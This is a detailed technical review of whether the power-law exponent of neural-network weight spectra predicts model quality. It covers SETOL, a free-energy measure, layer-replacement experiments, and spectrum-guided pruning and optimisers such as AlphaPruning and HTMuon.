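The derivation needs strong assumptions. Martin and Hinrichs make the network linear by replacing its activation functions with the identity. They treat the layers as statistically independent, dropping the terms that connect one layer to another because they don't know how to express them for matrices that aren't square. They also use approximations from physics that hold for very wide layers and at high "temperature", a parameter for the randomness of training. A single matrix can compute anything a stack of linear layers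 can, so the derivation can give each layer its own quality only because it assumes the layers are independent.

Martin and Hinrichs consider α = 2 ideal mainly because the best-trained layers they have seen tend towards this value. They also compare it to a phase boundary between generalization and overfitting, as in older physical models of learning. The argument from infinite variance doesn't single out α = 2. SETOL is compatible with this value, but they state that the theory does not require it for the best quality.

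SETOL does add a second condition for ideal learning, called the ERG condition after the exact renormalization group, a method for replacing a detailed physical system with a simpler one that behaves the same way at large scales. It requires the logarithms of the tail eigenvalues to sum to zero,

Σ ln λᵢ = 0,

which means that their product is 1. The condition comes from a change of variables in the average over students, which is simplest when it preserves volume.

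The fitting formula for α shows what this condition adds. Rearranged, it gives Σ ln λᵢ = n ln λ_min + n/(α − 1), which is zero when

λ_min = e^(−1/(α−1)).

To satisfy the ERG condition, the tail must start at about 0.37 for α = 2, 0.61 for α = 3 and 0.78 for α = 5. Any exponent can therefore satisfy it if the weights have the right scale. In the six-eigenvalue tail used earlier, the logarithms sum to 8.33. Halving every weight would bring the sum almost to zero and leave α at 2.44. If trained layers meet both conditions, that is a real regularity, but it involves the scale of the weights as well as the shape of the spectrum, and it depends on how one normalises WᵀW.

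Martin and Hinrichs tested the theory on a three-layer network. They checked whether the tail components alone could reproduce the network's test error, and whether the ERG condition came closer to holding as α approached 2. They report that the two conditions converged during training and met at the point after which accuracy began to fall. They also report good agreement in pretrained models, including VGG, ResNet, Llama and Falcon.

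These results support the claim that the two conditions tend to hold together. The larger conjecture, that a network whose layers all meet the conditions has the lowest error possible for its architecture and data, is much harder to test because nobody knows what the lowest possible error is. The grokking experiments count against 2 being the best exponent for every network, because the small network trained on digits reached its peak test accuracy when its mean exponent was 2.9.

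### Correlation traps and exponents below 2

SETOL applies to layers that represent new data as well as the training data. Martin and Hinrichs propose correlation traps and an exponent below 2 as signs that a layer fails this requirement.

Correlation traps, the eigenvalues that stay beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge after shuffling, can come from a few enormous weights or from an average weight that differs from zero. In a 1000 × 1000 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, dividing WᵀW by 1,000 puts the edge at 4. An average entry of 0.1 moves one eigenvalue out to about 12. A single large entry would have to exceed about 32 standard deviations to push an eigenvalue past the edge.

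The calculation shows that a harmless shift in the average weight could easily produce a trap. Martin and Hinrichs mention this possibility, since training does not explicitly control the average, and they don't claim that every trap harms the model. They suspect that some traps appear when training fails to find usable correlations, and that the extra eigenvalue then distorts the rest of the spectrum. Their example is a VGG16 layer whose spectrum looks almost random apart from a small shelf near the trap. A trap can also make α misleadingly low.

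In the three-layer network, smaller batches or a larger learning rate produced traps, and both performance and α fell. In the miniature AlexNet, smaller batches had lowered α while accuracy improved. Smaller batches can therefore lower α whether a network is getting better or worse. The shuffling test may help distinguish the two cases.

Martin and Hinrichs interpret an exponent below 2 as over-regularization, which they attribute to compensation between layers, as they did for Llama-65B. When they tested this by overloading one layer of the small network, the network's behaviour also began to depend on its earlier states, which they compare to the slow dynamics of glass. Their explanation fits the modular-addition Transformer less well, because that model did best on new examples when half of its exponents were below 2.

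They also advise against training a network to lower α directly. The easiest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum is to make the individual weights heavy-tailed, which would lower α without creating the correlations that lower it in well-trained networks.

### How heavy tails arise without heavy-tailed weights

Trained layers have heavy-tailed spectra even though their individual weights do not follow heavy-tailed distributions. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney use this fact to reject two familiar explanations of the tails. One is that the matrix entries are independent and heavy-tailed, and the other is that random training updates multiply the weights at the edge of stability. Either would produce heavy-tailed spectra, but would also make the individual weights heavy-tailed. The second mechanism also seems to occur mainly when training is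 chaotic.

The data are a more plausible source. Many large datasets have power-law spectra, and training could pass this structure on to the network. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney accept that this happens, but they argue that it can't be the only cause, because different architectures trained on the same data don't have similar exponents.

Their additional cause is structure in the matrix, which weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues. They model the strength of this repulsion with a parameter κ. For N eigenvalues, the joint density contains the factor

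∏ |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N),

taken over all pairs. Any two equal eigenvalues make the product zero, so close pairs are unlikely. When κ is as large as N, the repulsion is strong, and the eigenvalues form a crowded bulk with a sharp edge. When κ is small, each eigenvalue moves almost independently and some end up far from the rest.

Structure reduces κ because it leaves the eigenvectors less freedom. For example, a matrix that compares a network's 10 outputs across 100 examples is 1000 × 1000, arranged as a 100 × 100 grid of 10 × 10 blocks. Without any structure, κ is 1,000 for a matrix of this size. If the eigenvectors factor into a part for the outputs and a part for the examples, as some researchers think they nearly do in real networks, κ drops to about 10. If the matrix is diagonal, κ is 0.

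As κ goes to infinity, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. For finite κ, it follows the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has no upper edge. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney fitted this distribution to a layer of the miniature AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. An infinite κ, with spikes added where needed, matched the spectra in the first three phases, and κ values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 matched spectra with progressively heavier tails. The individual weights need not be heavy-tailed in any of these cases.

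The model explains heavy-looking spectra better than it explains α. Its pure power laws apply to matrices computed from the network's activations or gradients. For weight matrices, the tail of the density is proportional to

x^(−a) e^(−βx), with a = 1 − κ/2 − κ/(2γ),

where γ is the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer and β sets how soon the exponential factor takes over. Since κ and γ are positive, a is always below 1 and never reaches the range from 2 to 6. On logarithmic axes the slope is −(a + βx), so the tail becomes steeper as x grows. If this is the true form of the spectrum, a fitted α of 3 describes the slope near the chosen threshold and not a constant exponent. Such tails would also explain why likelihood tests could not distinguish most GPT-2 layers from an exponential.

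The connection with quality is weaker still. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney suggest that a smaller κ means a stronger built-in bias and therefore better generalization, but they call it "premature" to link their parameters precisely to generalization. Their one calculation of test error gives little support to the suggestion. For a regression on the network's activations, they find an error proportional to

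n^(−ℓ(2 + κ/(2γ) − κ/2)),

where n is the number of examples and ℓ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the regularization weakens as n grows. Because γ is below 1, the error falls faster when κ is larger, which means when the tail is lighter. This calculation concerns activations and a random target, so it need not carry over to weights.

### A free energy computed from the weights

Wilson and colleagues try to derive a measure of quality from statistics instead of starting with α. They split a network into its last weight matrix and the earlier layers, which produce the features. They ask how probable the training labels are given the features, averaged over all possible last-layer weights. Features that make the labels probable without finely tuned weights should generalize better. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy, so a lower value is better.

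Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming a squared-error loss, a bell-curve prior for the weights, and a network that fits its training data exactly with the smallest last-layer weights that can do so. The features then drop out of the formula, and only the eigenvalues of the last matrix remain, apart from terms that cancel between models trained on the same data:

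F = (η/2m) Σ λᵢ − (1/2m) Σ ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/η).

Here m is the number of eigenvalues, and η is the regularizer, a constant that sets the typical size of the weights under the prior. (Wilson and colleagues write it as λ.) The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises eigenvalues near zero.

The best η is the one that minimises F. Setting the derivative to zero gives η = m/Σλᵢ, which is 1/A, where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues. Substituting this value leaves

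F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G),

where G is the geometric mean. Multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies A and G by the same factor, so F is a shape measure like α. It is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

But the same change to a spectrum can improve one measure and worsen the other. Suppose a layer has only the six eigenvalues of the earlier example. Their arithmetic mean is 4.9 and their geometric mean is 4.0, so F is 1.52. Doubling the largest eigenvalue from 12 to 24 raises F to 1.63, which is worse, but lowers α from 2.44 to 2.23, which is better according to HT-SR.

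The same conflict appears in ideal power laws. If a whole spectrum follows a power law with α above 2, then

ln(A/G) = ln((α − 1)/(α − 2)) − 1/(α − 1).

For a pure power-law spectrum, ln(A/G), where A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues, equals 0.07 at α = 4, 0.19 at α = 3 and 0.43 at α = 2.5. It grows without limit as α approaches 2, so the free energy is worst near the exponent that SETOL calls ideal. Real spectra also contain small eigenvalues, which strongly affect G but fall below the cutoff used to fit α. The ratio also depends on the matrix's shape. For large untrained matrices, ln(A/G) is 1 if the matrix is square but 0.14 if it is four times as long as it is wide.

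### The optimal-heaviness theorem

To connect the free energy with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues assume that the spectrum follows the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. They define its heaviness as h = κ/β and prove two results for very large matrices whose smallest eigenvalue approaches zero:

- For a fixed κ, the free energy has a single minimum, at h* = 2γ/η.
- If h stays at this optimum, the free energy falls as κ rises.

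The name "heaviness" is misleading here because h is exactly 2γ times the mean eigenvalue in this distribution. The first result therefore implies that the mean eigenvalue should be 1/η, which is a condition on the size of the weights.

The second result does concern shape, but it favours lighter tails. The variance of the eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean is γ + 2γ/κ, so at a fixed mean a larger κ gives a narrower spectrum. The free energy approaches its lowest value as the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law, the spectrum of an untrained layer. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a network with such a spectrum generally can't fit a complex training set. Among networks that do fit, their measure favours the ones closest to the Marchenko–Pastur law. A heavy tail would then be a consequence of fitting the data, and a good network's tail would be no heavier than the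 fit requires.

### Results on Pythia, Qwen3.5 and image models

Wilson and colleagues compared the free energy of the final layer with test accuracy in two families of language models. In both families, lower free energy tended to go with higher accuracy, as predicted. Among six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the rank correlation was −0.66 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Among six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, it was −0.77 on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro.

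With six models in each family, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, so neither result is significant. Random orderings would produce correlations at least this strong about 18 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. The two families are more suggestive together, because their average correlation of about −0.71 is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. But larger models are generally more accurate, and the comparison can't show that free energy predicts accuracy beyond what the number of parameters already does.

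The theory is also difficult to apply to these models. Its derivation requires a model to fit its training data exactly, which language models usually don't do. Language models also have more possible output tokens than features, which calls for a second version of the formula. Wilson and colleagues say that this version does not immediately allow comparisons between models of different widths, which both families contain.

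The results for image models cover more networks and include α. The table gives rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy. A good measure should correlate negatively with accuracy, since smaller values of both measures are supposed to indicate better models.

| Image models | Free energy | α |
|---|---|---|
| Current models, apart from the next two groups | −0.71 | 0.58 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.08 |
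| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Older weights of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The free energy works well in the first group and fails in the rest. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer, which would explain the second group and the VGG models in the fourth. For vision transformers, they suspect that splitting the network into features and a last layer is too crude. These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the failures, and someone with a new architecture would not know in advance which group it belongs to.

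The exponent α does worse, with the wrong sign in three of the four groups, and Wilson and colleagues call it a poor predictor of quality. Their evidence supports a different function of the same kind of spectrum, not α itself. That function uses all the eigenvalues of the last layer and can give lighter tails a better score.

The training-time results look stronger, but those for image networks depend on how η was set. During the training of two ResNet50 image networks, the free energy correlated with test error at 0.927 and 0.984, and the error was lowest when h equalled its optimum h*. Wilson and colleagues had set η to 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue at the point of lowest test error. Since h equals h* exactly when the mean eigenvalue is 1/η, this choice guarantees the match at that point. When they instead recalculated η at each stage from the weights alone, the correlation for the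 image networks became very poor.

Both ways of setting η worked for Pythia, but the results depended on the layer. The theory covers only the final layer. In the deeper layers of Pythia-12B, the free energy of most query and key matrices changed strongly in the wrong direction, although it worked well in Pythia-2.8B.

The free energy also differs from α in an experiment with shuffled labels. Once a ResNet18 had memorised its random labels, the free energy had a correlation of 0.819 with its test error. However, the value of the free energy did not separate the untrained network from the trained ones. This is a serious weakness for detecting undertrained layers, the task at which α does best.

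### Networks simple enough to solve

None of these theories calculates both the spectrum and the test error from the training problem. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates both this way for two kinds of very simple network. The paper comes from a group in Paris and Lausanne that is independent of the researchers who developed HT-SR.

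One of their networks has two layers and squares its hidden values instead of applying ReLU. A second network of the same type, the teacher, generates noisy training labels. The i-th largest eigenvalue of the teacher's weights is proportional to i^(−s), so the teacher's spectrum follows a power law with α = 1 + 1/s. Training minimises squared error plus weight decay, which is equivalent to a known problem in signal processing, recovering a matrix with a few large eigenvalues from indirect measurements. Defilippis and colleagues use that field's tools to calculate the outcome.

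With n noisy examples of d numbers each, and n/d large but well below d, the test error beyond the unavoidable noise falls at best as

(n/d)^(−1 + 1/(2s)) = (n/d)^(−(3−α)/2).

Doubling the data cuts this error by about 16 per cent if α = 2.5, 29 per cent if α = 2 and 41 per cent if α = 1.5, with no abrupt change at α = 2. Learning is faster when the tails are heavier because a few directions then account for most of what there is to learn.

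Defilippis and colleagues also divide the error into parts due to underfitting, overfitting and approximation, and connect each part to the spectrum of the trained weights. With too little weight decay, for example, the network starts to fit the noise as n/d approaches d, and its error rises to a peak. They present this analysis as theoretical validation of what Martin and his co-authors observed. It gives the clearest reason why a power-law tail should appear when a network learns well, which is that the network has recovered the largest eigenvalues of the target, and these follow a power law.

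Defilippis and colleagues assume that power law at the start, and their result depends on it. They also apply their equations beyond the conditions covered by existing proofs, although their simulations closely match the predictions. The inputs are random numbers, and the networks are far simpler than a Transformer.

Even within this model, α is mainly a property of the task. Two networks that learn the same task should recover the same exponent, but the better one would recover more of the tail above the noise. The number of eigenvalues that follow the power law might therefore be a better guide to which network is better than the exponent, which would differ little between them.

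## Does the exponent cause quality or only accompany it?

Heavy tails might go with good performance because they help a network perform well, or because they are a by-product of learning. If they help, giving a network a heavier tail should improve it, whereas adding or removing a by-product should have little effect on performance. Comparing finished models can't show which explanation is right, because learning changes α and the test scores at the same time. That requires changing α directly and then measuring performance.

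Mason-Williams and colleagues did this in several ways, and their results favour the by-product explanation. They also conclude that α has no relation to generalization, a stronger claim that most of their experiments don't establish. Other researchers have used α to prune and train language models, often with good results, which also need an explanation.

### Resetting the layers of small networks

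Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks to read digits. Each network has six weight matrices, and on average the networks classify 96.8 per cent of test digits correctly. After training, the researchers reset only one layer to the weights it had before training (re-initialisation). In separate runs, they replaced the layer's weights with new random draws from the same distribution (re-randomisation).

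| Layer | Accuracy lost after re-initialisation (points) | Accuracy lost after re-randomisation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

The networks lost little accuracy when layers 3 to 5 were reset to their initial random weights, but lost more when those layers were given new random weights. The replaced layer's exponent, α, usually rose far above 6, whether or not accuracy survived. Within layers, the rank correlation between α and accuracy averaged −0.05.

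From this, Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that if two networks compute the same function and have very different exponents, α can't be measuring how good the function is. They take the strategy from Laurent Dinh and colleagues, who in 2017 changed the flatness of a network's minimum, then a popular predictor of generalization, without changing the network's outputs. Dinh's changes left the function exactly the same, as does the ReLU rescaling that undermines norms, but resetting a layer changes the function. Resetting layer 4 raised the error rate from 3.2 to 4.6 per cent, an increase of over 40 per cent in the number of mistakes, and resetting layer 3 raised it by about 60 per cent. The reset networks still agreed with the originals on 96 to 97 per cent of test digits, but they were slightly worse, and α moved in the direction that HT-SR associates with lower quality.

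The contrast between the two columns of the table is weak evidence against α specifically. A layer's initial weights and a fresh random draw come from the same distribution, so no formula that uses only that layer's weights could distinguish them except by luck. The initial weights are useful because the other layers adapted to them. Mason-Williams and colleagues found some support for this when they gave a random layer the signs of the initial weights but kept its random magnitudes, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. This dependence on other layers limits α and every other measure that examines layers one at a time.

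They recommend measures that use data instead. One of these counts how often whether a neuron activates changes when the layer is replaced, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.78. But it requires the original trained layer for comparison, which a person judging a downloaded model doesn't have.

### Random layers in GPT-2 and Pythia

Mason-Williams and colleagues also re-randomised the matrices of GPT2-small and GPT2-large, ten times each, and found almost no correlation between the new α and performance. The developers of Pythia-1B published its initial weights, so the researchers could try both kinds of replacement on that model.

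Because that correlation covers only random matrices, a better test of whether α can detect them is how many landed outside HT-SR's good range:

| | GPT2-small | GPT2-large | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements | 490 | 1,450 | 128 |
| With α outside 2 to 6 | 483 | 1,442 | 128 |
| Accuracy of the intact model | 39.1% | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Average accuracy afterwards, by type of matrix | 35–36% | 42–44% | 32–43% |

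(The last row leaves out the matrix that encodes word positions in GPT-2. Replacing it reduced accuracy to 7.3 per cent in the small model and 8.9 in the large one.)

Nearly every random matrix had an exponent outside the range of 2 to 6, typically between 10 and 35. That result is correct for the layer itself, because HT-SR attributes heavy tails to correlations that training builds into the weights, and a random matrix has none. The check is less reliable for small matrices. About 17 per cent of untrained 512 × 512 layers and 43 per cent of the random replacements for ResNet34's small downsampling layers had exponents in that range.

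In Pythia-1B, re-initialisation lowered average accuracy from 47.7 per cent to between 41 and 43 for three types of matrix, and to 33 for the first matrix of the feed-forward part. Each of these losses is larger than the 4.8 points that separate GPT2-small from GPT2-large, so Mason-Williams and colleagues are generous in writing that accuracy "is typically preserved". Unlike in the digit networks, restoring the initial weights was hardly better than using new random ones. This suggests that the layers with high exponents in Pythia had learned something that mattered for accuracy.

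The results for GPT2-large are much stronger evidence for their argument. Replacing the stacked query, key and value weights of one block with random numbers worsened its results by only 0.3 points on average, even though the exponents of the random weights averaged 22.9.

They also tested α as a classifier, using a value between 2 and 6 to predict that a replacement would leave the model within 10 per cent of its original accuracy. The published table seems to swap the columns for precision and true positive rate. For GPT2-small the "true positive rate" is 0.714, which is 5 out of 7, and exactly 7 replacements had an α in that range. If the columns are swapped, 71 per cent of the replacements inside the range preserved accuracy, against 90 per cent of those outside it. For GPT2-large the figures are 88 and 97 per cent. Their conclusion still holds after this correction, since random layers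 with α in the range were no more likely to preserve accuracy. But with only 7 cases inside the range for GPT2-small and 8 for GPT2-large, the comparison can't show much more than that.

### From one layer to the whole model

In these experiments, we can't infer the quality of the model from a layer's exponent. GPT2-large has a mean exponent ᾱ of 4.01 over 145 matrices. Randomising one of its stacked attention matrices raises ᾱ by about 0.13, close to the whole gap between GPT2-large and GPT2-small, but lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. Randomising the position matrix raises ᾱ by only about 0.06 but destroys the model's performance. α does not measure how much the model depends on a given matrix.

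Martin and Hinrichs present α as a measure of quality for both single layers and whole models. The replacement experiments weaken the case for whole models much more than the case for single layers.

Experiments that alter a trained model don't directly affect comparisons between unaltered models. In ordinary training, every layer learns at once from the same data, so the state of one layer may be informative about the state of the others. A correlation between ᾱ and quality could therefore hold among ordinary models even though replacing a layer breaks it. HT-SR's proponents can also point to restrictions they published before the critique, chiefly that the theory concerns well-tuned models, which would exclude a network with a transplanted random layer.

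Ordinary models contain layers they barely need, and most individual matrices in GPT2-large seem to be barely needed. Two good models could therefore perform almost equally well but differ in ᾱ because those layers learned different amounts. This could produce differences of a few tenths between well-trained models. It is harder to explain a model with exponents above 10 in many layers this way, because a network that tolerates the loss of one layer may not tolerate the loss of many.

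### Training with the spectrum held fixed

A more direct test is to choose α in advance and train the network without letting it change. Any weight matrix can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ,

where Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values, and U and V are orthogonal matrices that set the output and input directions. Freezing Σ freezes the spectrum, so α stays constant while U and V learn.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to read digits, fixing every layer's exponent between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, with ten networks per group. They report no statistically meaningful difference in accuracy between the groups. The group with the highest exponents reached 90.2 per cent. All the groups fell well short of the 96.8 per cent that normal training gives, which they attribute to frozen singular values strongly restricting learning.

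This evidence is not decisive, because the networks tested performed poorly. A single linear layer with no hidden units gets about 92 per cent on digit recognition, so 90.2 per cent is poor for a network with five hidden layers. A property needed for good performance might not show up among networks this weak.

The experiment's other weakness is that its singular values came from random initialisations, selected because their fitted exponent fell in the desired range. All three groups therefore seem to have used the spectra of ordinary random matrices, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law whatever exponent the fitting program returns. In the group with α between 2 and 6, several layers had an average α of about 5, compared with about 4.2 for the same layers after normal training. The experiment varied the fitted exponent more than the tail of the spectrum. It does show that an exponent in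 the good range isn't enough for good performance, and that these networks could do equally well with an exponent outside that range.

In a companion experiment that changed the spectra more, Mason-Williams and colleagues started every layer with all its singular values equal to 1, then trained only some of the three factors for 30 passes through the data. Equal singular values leave no tail to fit, and the program returned exponents of around 100,000.

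| Factors trained | Test accuracy | Mean α at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Σ | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| U | 93.2% | about 100,000 |
| V | 94.9% | about 100,000 |
| U and V | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| U and Σ | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| Σ and V | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| U, Σ and V | 97.5% | 34.5 |

The network with the lowest α was by far the worst, and the best one finished with a mean α far outside HT-SR's range of 2 to 6. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a network can generalize without an α in that range. Most of the learning changed the directions of the singular vectors, which α does not measure.

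The singular values still had some effect, since letting them change along with U and V reduced the error rate from 4.5 to 2.5 per cent. In the fully trained network, the mean exponent fell steadily from 249 after the first pass to 34.5 after the last, while accuracy rose. The exponent therefore moved in the direction HT-SR predicts, although its final value did not match the theory.

### Does initialisation explain the usual range?

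An α between 2 and 6 may not be necessary for a good model, but many good models have it. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of how people initialise networks.

To test this, researchers took random initial spectra, divided the singular values by the largest one and raised them to a power. A power of 0 makes all the singular values equal, and a very large power shrinks all but the largest towards zero. They trained 410 networks, using 41 powers with 10 random starts each. Networks that started with a high exponent tended to finish with a high one, and the relation was clearer when each fitted tail had to contain at least 50 eigenvalues. Networks with standard initialisations finished with exponents between 2 and 6. Many that started from flatter spectra finished above 6 and still classified digits well.

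The networks that started with a mean α between about 1 and 3 failed to learn and kept their low exponents. Imposing a heavy tail made performance worse, presumably because a layer with such a tail passes on almost nothing except along a few arbitrary directions. When training produces the low exponent, the strong directions are instead ones that proved useful during training.

Initialisation can't be the whole explanation. Untrained 512 × 512 layers have a mean exponent of about 11, which falls to about 4.2 after training, so training is mostly responsible for bringing them into the range. Mason-Williams and colleagues accept this, and say their results also support the idea that ordinary training pushes spectra towards heavier tails.

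The explanation may also not apply well to language models, which train for much longer and usually with weight decay. At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. With an average learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the initial weights shrink to e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of their original size. Almost everything in the final matrix then comes from training. The starting spectrum could still influence what the network learns early on, but testing this would require repeating the experiment on a language model.

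Other design choices also shift α. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, for example, switching to Dynamic Tanh shifted it. The usual range of α probably reflects practices that most developers share, including initialisation.

### Using α to decide how much to prune

Pruning removes weights from a trained model by setting them to zero, and the sparsity is the share removed. The simplest approach removes the same share from every layer. Lu, Zhou and colleagues, in *AlphaPruning* (2024), remove less from blocks with heavy tails, on the grounds that those blocks have learned more. The method works as follows:

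1. Fit α to every matrix with the Hill estimator, placing the threshold at the peak of the histogram.
2. Average the exponents within each transformer block to get q₁, …, q_L.
3. Give block i the sparsity η · [(qᵢ − q_min)/(q_max − q_min) · (s₂ − s₁) + s₁].
4. Choose η so that the whole model reaches the target sparsity.

The constants s₁ and s₂ set how unequally the blocks may be pruned. Lu and colleagues set them to 1 − τ and 1 + τ and tune τ. Suppose three blocks of equal size have average exponents of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, the target is to remove 70 per cent of the weights overall, and τ is 0.2. The bracketed terms are then 0.8, 0.93 and 1.2, η is 0.716, and the blocks lose 57, 67 and 86 per cent of their weights.

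A separate method then determines which weights to remove within a block. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also uses the size of each weight's inputs, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those removed. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text at 70 per cent sparsity. OWL, a rival method, divides the sparsity between blocks based on unusually large activations.

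| | Uniform | OWL | AlphaPruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, magnitude | 48,419 | 19,528 | 231 |
| LLaMA-7B, Wanda | 85.8 | 24.6 | 23.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT | 26.3 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, magnitude | 84,527 | 11,465 | 2,029 |
| LLaMA-13B, Wanda | 54.0 | 17.2 | 14.2 |
| LLaMA-13B, SparseGPT | 18.9 | 14.6 | 12.8 |

The unpruned models have perplexities of 5.68 and 5.09. The largest improvements are in the magnitude-pruning rows, where every version of the model is useless. With the better pruning methods, AlphaPruning clearly beats uniform sparsity and usually beats OWL by a little. Brief fine-tuning shrinks its advantage over uniform sparsity. For LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT, fine-tuning lowers perplexity from 26.3 to 11.2 with uniform sparsity and from 18.5 to 10.95 with AlphaPruning.

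The advantage also depends on pruning heavily. At 50 per cent sparsity, LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda has a perplexity of 7.18 under AlphaPruning and 7.26 under uniform sparsity. With SparseGPT, AlphaPruning is slightly worse, at 7.30 against 7.22.

Lu and colleagues tested α and other measures in the same formula, which makes the comparison fair. With Wanda at 70 per cent sparsity, perplexity was 23.9 using α, 27.6 using α̂, 59.8 using the Frobenius norm and 246.8 using the spectral norm. The shape of the spectrum was therefore a much better guide than the size of the weights for comparing the blocks of one model.

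Hu and colleagues later replaced the exponent in AlphaPruning with the one from FARMS, which fits α to blocks of equal shape. For LLaMA-13B at 70 per cent sparsity, perplexity fell from 2,029 to 414. The starting figure matches the one for magnitude pruning in the table. The improved perplexity is still about 80 times that of the unpruned model, and far worse than what plain AlphaPruning achieves with Wanda. The result does suggest that part of the variation in the ordinary exponent that AlphaPruning relied on came from matrix shape, not training.

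### Why a good pruning rule cannot rank models

AlphaPruning's formula uses only each block's position between the lowest and highest exponents in the same model. Adding 10 to every exponent, or doubling them all, would leave every sparsity unchanged. We therefore can't infer from the rule's success whether 2 to 6 is a good range for the exponents, or whether a model with a lower mean exponent is better.

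It is also uncertain whether the rule works because α measures how well a block has learned. In the LLaMA models, early blocks tend to have lower exponents, so AlphaPruning mostly protects the early blocks and prunes the later ones. OWL produces a similar pattern without using the spectrum. Lu and colleagues cite two other studies that compared the activations of neighbouring layers and found the later layers more redundant. The baselines Lu and colleagues list don't include a rule that ignores α and prunes more with depth, which would be an informative comparison.

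Below 50 per cent sparsity, the rule worked slightly better when it set a sparsity for each matrix separately than when it used block averages. At 70 per cent, separate settings gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 58.7 with Wanda, against 23.9 with block averages. If α measured the quality of each matrix, one might expect separate settings to work better there too. Averaging may help by reducing noise in the fits. It may also remove differences between types of matrix, such as the lower exponents of query and key matrices in LLaMA-7B.

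The most telling result comes from low-rank approximation, another kind of compression, which keeps a matrix's largest singular values and discards the smallest. Lu and colleagues found that it works better under the opposite rule, with heavy-tailed layers compressed *more*. When a few directions dominate a matrix, discarding the weak ones does little harm, whereas deleting individual weights also disturbs the strong ones. In both cases α is useful because it describes how a layer divides its strength among directions, and it can do this without measuring quality.

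Lu and colleagues offer some evidence at the level of whole models. Pruning LLaMA models raised both perplexity and the mean exponent, and AlphaPruning raised both by less than uniform pruning did. But AlphaPruning is designed to prune the blocks with the lowest exponents the least, so it would tend to leave a lower mean whether or not the mean reflects quality.

### Using α during training

AlphaDecay, which Di He and co-authors proposed in 2025, applies similar reasoning to weight decay. It measures α for each matrix during training and gives weaker decay to the heavy-tailed ones and stronger decay to the rest, to even out the exponents. In a small Llama-style model it reached a perplexity of 22.55, against 23.14 with uniform decay. It also beat other methods that adapt weight decay during training. In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite an improvement of 0.11 over the Adam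 optimiser for a model with a billion parameters.

These gains are modest but useful for a change that adds little overhead, but their cause is unclear. Query and key matrices tend to have the lowest exponents, so AlphaDecay may in practice be giving attention and feed-forward matrices different amounts of decay, and fixed settings for each type might work as well. Fan and colleagues found that weight decay mainly changes the scale of the singular values and has little effect on their shape, which suggests that AlphaDecay may instead help by adjusting the relative sizes of the matrices, with α only determining which ones to adjust.

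HTMuon never computes α during training and applies the same setting to every layer. Pang and colleagues based it on Muon, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each weight matrix's gradients and sets all the singular values of that average to 1 before updating the weights. Every direction then gets an equally large update, including directions that contain mostly noise. HTMuon instead raises the singular values to the power p = 0.125, so values of 100, 10 and 1 become 1.78, 1.33 and 1.

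If the k-th singular value is proportional to k^(−s), the spectrum has α = 1 + 1/(2s), and raising the singular values to the power p changes α to 1 + 1/(2sp). HTMuon therefore turns gradients with α = 2 into an update with α = 9, while Muon's update has no tail.

| Perplexity | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-60M | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| LLaMA-135M | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| LLaMA-350M | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
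| LLaMA-1B | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |
| GPT2-small | 25.19 | 22.46 | 22.20 |

HTMuon had the lowest perplexity at every size, and in the Llama-style models whose spectra Pang and colleagues plotted, most layers also had lower exponents than under Muon. (The billion-parameter run used HTMuon only at every fifth step, because the full version is slow. For LLaMA-135M it took 6.6 hours, against 1.4 for Muon.)

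HTMuon's two largest gains may be partly due to tuning. For the 60- and 135-million-parameter models, Muon did best at 0.01, the lowest learning rate that Pang and colleagues tried, so a lower one might have been better. For the 350-million-parameter model they included lower rates, Muon's best rate fell inside the range, and HTMuon's advantage was only 0.02. The smaller advantage could also be due to the larger model, so this isn't conclusive.

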